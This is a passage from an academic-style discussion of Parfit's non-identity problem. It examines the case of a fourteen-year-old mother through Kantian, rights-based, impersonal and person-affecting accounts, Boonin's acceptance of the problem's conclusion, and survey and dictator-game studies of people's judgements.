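Chambers, in *A Non-Solution to the Non-Identity Problem*, argues that the wrong lies in how the mother makes her decision. She draws on Kant's idea that to will an end is to commit oneself to the necessary means. Creating a person, in her sense, includes both giving birth and raising a child who can eventually act for himself. A woman who sets out to do this without being ready for the duties it will bring, or without thinking about them, fails to will well, and so wrongs the child she creates.

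The child has no genetic identity before conception. But Chambers says he already has a "moral identity" as the child his mother plans to create, and keeps it whichever egg and sperm he comes from. In practice, she should treat her decision as if it were about one child and ask when she could best do her duty to him.

Chambers then supposes that a well-off relative unexpectedly supports the mother and child, and would not have done so if the mother had waited. The child may now be better off than the later child would have been. Chambers thinks the mother still made a mistake, because she decided without considering what she would owe the child. Chambers's view differs from Parfit's here, since the later child would no longer have had the better start.

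One difficulty is that "the child she plans to create" could refer to the later child as well as the actual one, the same ambiguity as "her child" in the advisers' argument. Chambers is describing how a responsible person should think before having a child. She does not claim to have solved the non-identity problem, and she accepts that it is as strong as ever when we look back and ask what could have happened differently.

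She also changes the example by making the mother a "young woman", because a Kantian might hesitate to hold a teenager accountable while her rational capacities are still developing. But the mother in Parfit's case is fourteen, and if she is too young to be held accountable for her decision, it is doubtful on this account that she wrongs anyone.

### Parents who can give no child a good start

The second girl, who will soon be sterile, also gives her son a bad start. If every child has a right to a fixed standard of care, her son lacks what he is owed, just as the first girl's son does. One could say, as Harman does about harm, that she has a justification because she has no other chance to have a child. This is harder to say about rights, which many people understand as limits on what we may do even for a greater benefit. If her son has such a right, it is not obvious that her wish for a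 child overrides it.

A fixed standard also counts against parents in deep poverty who could not give a decent start to any child, and it is hard to believe that they wrong every child they have. Velleman's position on them is unclear. A standard of "good enough" circumstances may count against them, but he also says that parents must give whichever children they have as good a start as they can give any child, and poor parents may do that. Hurley and Weinberg do not set a standard, but they say that it should depend partly on the parents' motives and on whether they could easily have done better. That would probably clear the poor parents and the second girl. It also means that whether the first girl wrongs her son depends partly on what she could have done for a different child.

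Kavka's case of a couple who conceive a child in order to sell him into slavery shows both what rights can explain and where a fixed standard goes wrong. Hurley and Weinberg point out that if the child's life is worth living and his work modestly benefits others, we cannot explain the wrong by saying that the outcome is worse overall. We can easily explain it by appealing to the child's rights.

A couple who are slaves might have a child they love. He may live much as Kavka's child does, but the slaveholder has enslaved him, not his parents. The slaveholder could fulfil the child's right to freedom by freeing him tomorrow, but refuses to. Something similar is often true of poverty. Chambers notes that many parents in the United States cannot raise their children in a safe environment because of structural racism, and she does not require parents to guarantee results they do not fully control.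 Other people may also be partly to blame for the first girl's difficulty, if her school or family could have helped and did not, though nobody else is to blame for her being fourteen.

### A fourteen-year-old who cares

The American philosopher David Wasserman puts more weight on why people have children. In a 2005 article that Hurley and Weinberg quote, he argues that the role of parent carries duties. Parents' reasons for having a child "hardly need to be selfless", but should concern the child's own good and the prospect of a close, respectful and non-exploitative relationship. He wants his account to help answer questions such as whether a couple may have a child to save a sick sibling or to hold a failing marriage together. The second girl, the poor parents and the enslaved parents can all meet his requirement on parents' reasons.

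Wasserman (2009), in *Harms to Future People and Procreative Intentions*, makes the more surprising claim that if people intend to create someone who they believe can only have a shorter or harder life than others they might have created, he will have no complaint against them, though he might have had one if they had lacked that intention. This is surprising because intending a bad result usually seems worse than merely allowing it. The claim is easier to understand in the case of parents who want to bring up a child with a particular disability and welcome him as he is. Parents who did not care how hard his life would be could not tell him that they welcomed him in this way.

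If a girl of fourteen has a baby to keep a boyfriend, or without thinking about the child at all, her child may have a complaint on Wasserman's approach. Parfit does not say that his girl is indifferent to her child, though Hurley and Weinberg describe her as selfishly discounting his claims. Suppose that she wants a child to love, has listened to her advisers and knows that it will be hard, and then does everything for him that a girl her age can. If the wrong lies in a lack of proper concern, she does not wrong him, and it is difficult to see what complaint he could have against her.

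A girl who cares about her son may still give him as bad a start as a girl who doesn't, and people who think that Parfit's girl should have waited will probably think the same about this girl. But she can really care about her son without waiting until she could look after a child properly. The child who gained from her waiting would be a later child, and concern for the boy she has at fourteen gives her no reason to prevent him from existing.

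## Whether the better life of another child makes the choice wrong

The later child would have had a better start but never exists, so the girl cannot have harmed that child or violated its rights. If her choice was wrong because of what she could have given the later child, it was wrong even though it wronged no one. Premise (5) of the five-premise argument, that an act that wrongs no one is not morally wrong, would then be false.

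Premise (5) can be doubted for reasons that have nothing to do with the girl. Parfit imagines that we could all live for a thousand years by a method that made us unable to have children. Everyone chooses this, and human history ends when they die. Nobody is worse off, yet Parfit thinks these choices would be wrong, because of what later generations could have achieved. Even Boonin, who accepts the argument's conclusion, suggests that it is wrong not to prevent the destruction of something of great value at little cost, and that the human species has great value. He grants that this conflicts with premise (5), but replies that the conflict does not help to show that Wilma acts wrongly by conceiving a blind child now, because she destroys nothing.

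The girl destroys nothing either. To reject premise (5) in her case, we have to explain why it is wrong for her to create a good life when she could have created a better one.

### A worse outcome that is worse for nobody

Parfit's first explanation was a principle about outcomes, the Same Number Quality Claim, or Q. It applies to Same Number Choices, which affect who will exist but not how many. According to Q, if the same number of people would live either way, it is worse if those who live are worse off than those who would have lived. The girl has one child in either case, and the later child would probably have had a better life, so Q implies that it would have been better if she had waited.

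Parfit argues that if it is true in 1990 that it would be better for the girl to wait, then it is true in 2020 that it would have been better if she had waited. This has the uncomfortable implication that it would have been better if she had had another child instead of her son, who is a grown man by 2020. If we tell the girl beforehand that it would be better to wait, we cannot consistently deny this implication to her son later.

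Parfit believes that if he were this child, he could accept the claim. It means only that someone else would probably have had a better life than his, not that his existence is bad. It also does not imply that he ought to regret being born. A person who was lucky to get a job can admit that the firm would have done better with another candidate and still be glad he got it. Parfit thinks the mother perhaps ought to feel some moral regret, but that if she loves her child, it is not irrational for her to be glad, all things considered, that she had him.

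Q does not by itself contradict premise (5), because it is about which outcome is worse, not about which acts are wrong.

### Whether it matters that nobody loses

Parfit also asked whether an effect like this matters less because it is worse for no one. In his Depletion case, a community must choose whether to use up or conserve certain resources. Using them up would make the quality of life slightly higher for two centuries and then much lower for many centuries. The choice would also affect whom people marry and when they conceive, so eventually nobody alive would have existed under the other policy. Parfit thinks the great fall in the quality of life must give the community some reason not to deplete, and that this reason is just as strong as it would be if the same people would live either way. He calls this the No-Difference View.

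He argues for it with a choice between two medical programmes, only one of which can go ahead. The first would test pregnant women for a condition that disables the child they are carrying, and cure those who have it. The second would test women who plan to conceive for a different condition, which causes the same disability but always passes within two months, and advise those who have it to wait. Each programme would lead to 1,000 healthy children a year instead of 1,000 disabled ones. Cancelling the first would be worse for the children it would have cured, but cancelling the second would be worse for no one, because the women would have had different children if they had waited.

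Parfit judges the programmes equally worthwhile. Whichever one the planners cancel, the same number of people will have the disability. The only difference is that one group could have been cured, but Parfit stipulates that they never learn this, so it does not make their lives worse. He would prefer the second programme if it achieved results in a few more cases.

When he first wrote about the problem, Parfit assumed that most people would accept the No-Difference View. By 2017 he had found that many preferred what he called a Two-Tier View, on which bad effects count for less if they are worse for nobody. Someone who holds this view might say that having a child too young is bad, but that refusing help for a child one already has is worse. Parfit's objection uses three possible outcomes, in which the numbers show how long each person lives.

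| Outcome | Tom | Dick | Harry |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 80 | never exists |
| B | 80 | never exists | 60 |
| C | never exists | 60 | 80 |

Tom exists in both A and B, and lives twenty years longer in B. Dick's life in A is also twenty years longer than Harry's in B, but the Two-Tier View gives more weight to Tom's gain, so it ranks B above A. By the same reasoning, it ranks C above B because Harry lives longer in C, and A above C because Dick lives longer in A. Each outcome is then worse than one of the others, although each contains one life of sixty years and one of eighty. Parfit concludes that the three outcomes are equally good.

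The argument works against a ranking of outcomes, but Parfit allows that what we ought to do is a different matter. He finds it fairly plausible that we should sometimes give a smaller benefit to an existing person rather than a greater one to a merely possible person, even though this makes things go worse. So neglecting an existing child may still be a more serious wrong than having a child too young.

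### The two girls in numbers

Suppose we can measure how well a whole life goes, with zero for a life that is neither good nor bad for the person who lives it. The actual child's life would be at 40 and the later child's at 60, and the choice affects no one else. Q implies that it is better if the girl waits. The total view, which ranks outcomes by the sum of well-being, implies the same, since the sum is 20 higher if she waits. So does the average view, which ranks outcomes by well-being per person. If there are *n* other people with a combined well-being of *T*, the average is (*T* + 60)/(*n* + 1) if she waits and (*T* + 40)/(*n* + 1) if she does not.

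The second girl, who will soon be sterile, can have a child with a welfare level of 40 or no child. Q does not apply because the two outcomes contain different numbers of people. On the total view, having the child makes things better because it adds 40 to total welfare. On the average view, whether it makes things better depends on how well off everyone else is. If nine other people are at 50, her child lowers the average from 50 to 49, but if they are at 30, he raises it from 30 to 31. His own life is the same in both cases, and it is hard to believe that the happiness of strangers determines whether it is good that he exists.

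The total and average views both imply Q, but they can disagree about the second girl. Q therefore does not settle why it would have been better for the first girl to wait. Parfit used the name "Theory X" for the principle that would explain Q and also cover choices that affect how many people exist. He did not find it in the 1984 book.

The total view, an obvious candidate, implies that for any large population with very good lives, there is some much larger population whose existence would be better, even though its members' lives would be barely worth living. Parfit called this the Repugnant Conclusion and could not accept it. For example, a hundred billion people at level 1, whose lives are barely worth living, have a total well-being of a hundred billion, which exceeds the total of one billion for a million people at level 1,000.

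### Existence as a benefit

In the essay he submitted the day before he died, Parfit called his earlier appeal to impersonal principles such as Q "a bad mistake". Many people reject such principles because they think morality, so far as it concerns well-being, should be about what is good or bad *for people*. Parfit now thought he could explain the objection to the girl's choice in those terms.

Parfit had to show that a person can benefit from being caused to exist, a question he had left open in 1984. He now rejected the view that a benefit must leave someone better off than he would otherwise have been, and argued that most benefits are good in themselves. Having friends is better than having none, but friendship is not good merely because of that comparison. He also imagined Sam, who would either have fifty years of suffering or never exist. Sam's life would clearly be bad for him, even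 though there would be no Sam to be better off if he never existed. Parfit argued that if a life can be bad for someone in this way, it can also be good for someone in the same way. He followed the philosopher Jeff McMahan in calling such goods existential benefits.

Many people think that we have a strong reason not to create a miserable person but no reason to create a happy one. Parfit's argument does not fully refute this belief, because someone could agree that a happy life benefits the person who lives it but still deny that we have any reason to provide that benefit. Parfit accepts that our reasons not to harm may be stronger than our reasons to benefit, but he thinks the difference is only one of degree.

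Parfit uses existential benefits to state the Wide Principle, on which an outcome is in one way worse if it benefits people less than the alternative would have, even if the two outcomes benefit different people. The first girl gives her son a benefit of 40. If she had waited, she would have given another child a benefit of 60. Her choice is good for her son, but the outcome is still worse because it is less good for people than the alternative.

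Risberg doubts that a view of this kind is about effects on people. Discussing a similar proposal by Nils Holtug, he calls the label "person-affecting" misleading because such views bring in an impersonal element. The girl's case gives him some support, since her son has received a benefit and the only objection to it is that someone else would have received a larger one.

The Wide Principle also applies to the second girl. If she has no child, nobody receives the benefit of 40, so that outcome is in one way worse. The same is true whenever a couple could have a happy child and decide not to. The outcome may be better in other ways, and an outcome can be worse without anyone having acted wrongly. But the principle still implies that everyone who could have a happy child has some reason to have one, which many people deny.

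The Repugnant Conclusion also returns if we simply add up the benefits. Parfit tries to avoid it by counting both the total benefit to people and the benefit to each person. The hundred billion people at level 1 receive a hundred times more in total than the million at level 1,000, but each receives a thousand times less, and Parfit thinks this difference per person matters more. He gives no general rule for weighing the two, and he admits that the importance of the total benefit might be a premise in more complicated arguments for the Repugnant Conclusion.

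### Boonin's case for accepting the conclusion

Boonin agrees that choices like the girl's can make things go much worse. He thinks an outcome can be worse even if it is worse for no one, but that an act cannot be wrong unless it is worse for someone. He defends this view partly by objecting to every other solution, and partly by arguing that the conclusion that such choices are not wrong is less implausible than it first appears.

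One of his arguments combines the case of Betty, whose child was bound to be blind, with that of Jane, who has two happy children and could have a third. The good and bad effects on everybody else would balance out, but Jane slightly prefers not to have another child, and does not. Most people think that neither woman acts wrongly. Gardner, reviewing Boonin's book, sets out the argument that Boonin builds on such judgements. If it is permissible to have a blind child rather than none, and permissible to have no child rather than a sighted one, then, by transitivity, it is permissible to have a blind child rather than a sighted one. The same reasoning would imply that the first girl does not act wrongly. The second girl may have a child at 40 rather than none, and a woman may have no child rather than one at 60, so a girl may have a child at 40 rather than one at 60.

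A rescue case that Parfit uses for a different purpose casts doubt on this pattern of reasoning. In it, you can save a stranger only at great risk to your own life, and you may either save the stranger or do nothing. But if you could save two strangers at the same risk, it would be wrong to save only one, even though you would be free to save neither. The risk is a good enough reason not to help at all, but once you have accepted it, it gives you no reason to save one rather than both.

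Boonin would say that Jane is different, because having a third child would be very little burden to her. He supports this with the case of Claire, who would only slightly prefer not to be a surrogate mother for $50,000. Fiona Woollard, reviewing the book, doubts that we judge these cases as Boonin describes them. Pregnancy is painful, risky and life-altering, and our intuitions may not change when we are told that the burden is small. If we excuse Jane because pregnancy and motherhood are great burdens, her case is like the rescue. The first girl takes on those burdens whichever child she has, so we cannot excuse her from waiting because of them.

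Boonin's comparison with organ donation is harder to answer. You do not have to give a kidney to a stranger, but if you decide to give one, you may give it to a blind person rather than to a sighted person whose life would go better. So it is sometimes permissible to do less good than you could, even when doing more would require no greater sacrifice. However, the blind person and the sighted person both exist and need the kidney, and part of the reason for not favouring the sighted person is that the blind person has an equal claim to be saved. Neither of the girl's possible children has a claim to be created. Boonin himself thinks it may well be wrong to give the kidney to someone whose life is barely worth living when it could go to someone whose life would be far better.

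Boonin's conclusion is harder to accept in large cases, such as Parfit's risky energy policy, which makes a society slightly richer but releases toxic waste that kills tens of thousands of people five hundred years later. Boonin compares this with the United States refusing to spend more on humanitarian aid that would save about as many lives at about the same cost to its citizens. He thinks it plausible that this refusal would not be immoral. Woollard does not find his conclusion about Wilma extremely implausible, but she objects that polluters seem to *do* something to their victims, whereas a country that withholds aid only lets people die. She adds that Boonin may have shown only that nobody has yet explained how we wrong these future people, not that we do not wrong them.

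Parfit replied with the principle that an act which makes the outcome much worse is wrong if the agent had an alternative that was worse for nobody, violated no rights and had no other moral flaw. He added the last conditions to set aside the question of how much morality can demand of us. When the better act required no sacrifice, he found it more plausible that the worse act is wrong than that an act can be wrong only if it is worse for someone.

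The first girl seems to meet his conditions. Her advisers told her that waiting would be better for her too, and Parfit thought this was probably true. If so, waiting would have been worse for nobody, and she acted wrongly if the difference between the two children's lives is large enough to count as "much worse". This verdict is stronger than the one in the 1984 book.

But under this principle, too many acts may be wrong. Suppose that Jane has no preference, and that having a third child would make nobody worse off. If failing to create a happy person makes things go much worse, as it might under the Wide Principle, she acts wrongly by not having the child. Parfit could restrict his principle to Same Number Choices, but he would then need to explain why a possible child's well-being can make an act wrong when another child would be born instead, but not when no child would be born.

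Gardner thinks the dispute over "wrong" obscures a more basic question: whether there is any reason against the choice. Reasoning much like Boonin's would show that Wilma has no reason to wait, and Gardner finds this even harder to believe than that she acts permissibly. If there is a reason against having a blind child even when the alternative is no child, that reason still applies when the alternative is a sighted child, and other considerations are less likely to outweigh it.

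### What people think when researchers ask them

According to Boonin, the non-identity problem arises only because so many people find its conclusion implausible. In *Is the non-identity problem relevant to public health and policy?*, Doolabh, Caviola and colleagues (2019) put both the girl's case and Depletion to 763 people recruited through an advertisement on the website of the magazine *Aeon*. Half had a graduate degree, though only 9% had studied philosophy at that level, and 20% had already read about the problem. Participants received an explanation of the problem, then answered questions about the two cases on a scale from 1 (strongly agree) to 7 (strongly disagree).

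| Statement | The girl | Depletion |
|---|---|---|
| The choice is wrong | 4.05 | 2.53 |
| It harms the child or future people | 3.95 | 2.37 |
| They could blame those who chose | 3.74 | 2.11 |

The respondents were split on whether the girl acted wrongly, but most thought Depletion was wrong. Doolabh and colleagues suggest that the answers differed because many people already had views about conservation but not about intentional teenage pregnancy. People may also be reluctant to condemn a fourteen-year-old, or think that having a child is her own decision. The respondents were not asked whether it would have been better if she had waited, so the survey does not test Parfit's claim that most people think so.

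The answers about blame fit Parfit's explanation badly. He thinks the objection to the girl's choice is that she could have given another child a better life, yet the respondents agreed more readily that her actual child could blame her than that her choice was wrong. Doolabh and colleagues infer that people either misunderstood the problem or do not share the comparative view of harm.

Kopec and Bruner (2022) adapted the dictator game, in which one person receives a dollar and decides how much to give to a stranger. In their version, each of eleven possible amounts, from nothing to the whole dollar, was assigned to a different stranger, so the amount chosen also determined who received it. Nasgowitz and Soto-Mota (2025), in *Do People See a Problem in the Non-Identity Problem?*, report that 177 people played each version. Participants gave away an average of 23.38% of the money in the ordinary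 game and 15.5% in the new one, and the proportion who kept everything was 32% in the ordinary game and 45% in the new one. Kopec and Bruner took this as a sign that non-identity could weaken people's motivation to act on problems like climate change.

People might also give less because there are eleven possible recipients instead of one. To test this, Nasgowitz and Soto-Mota added a third game, in which a computer picked one of eleven strangers at random after the participant had chosen an amount. They recruited 841 people in the United States, kept 823 and analysed 814. In the first game each person played, they found no significant difference in the average amount given, which was 28.6% overall. After adjusting for differences between the groups, people gave 2.7 percentage points more when the amount determined the recipient than in the ordinary game, with a margin of error of about four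 points. That is hard to reconcile with the fall of almost eight points that Kopec and Bruner found.

Nasgowitz and Soto-Mota compared each person's choices across all three games. People gave slightly less in both games with eleven strangers than in the ordinary game, and the average barely differed between those two. About two-thirds gave the same amount every time, while 12% gave less when their choice determined the recipient than when chance did. Nasgowitz and Soto-Mota conclude that most people hold the No-Difference View. This goes somewhat beyond their results, because all eleven strangers already exist, and the ten who receive nothing miss out on money they might have had. When the girl has a child at fourteen, there is no later child who misses out. Most participants also agreed that depleting resources harms future people, but someone who accepts Harman's or Gardner's account of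 harm would agree without holding the No-Difference View.

Such studies can show how widely people share a judgement and whether learning about the problem changes what they do. These findings matter to Boonin's method because he rejects any solution whose implications are less plausible than the conclusion it avoids. The studies cannot show that a common judgement is true, and a sample of *Aeon* readers is weak evidence even of how common it is. But an average of 4.05 is a reason not to assume, as much of the literature does, that the girl acted wrongly and that the only question is why.
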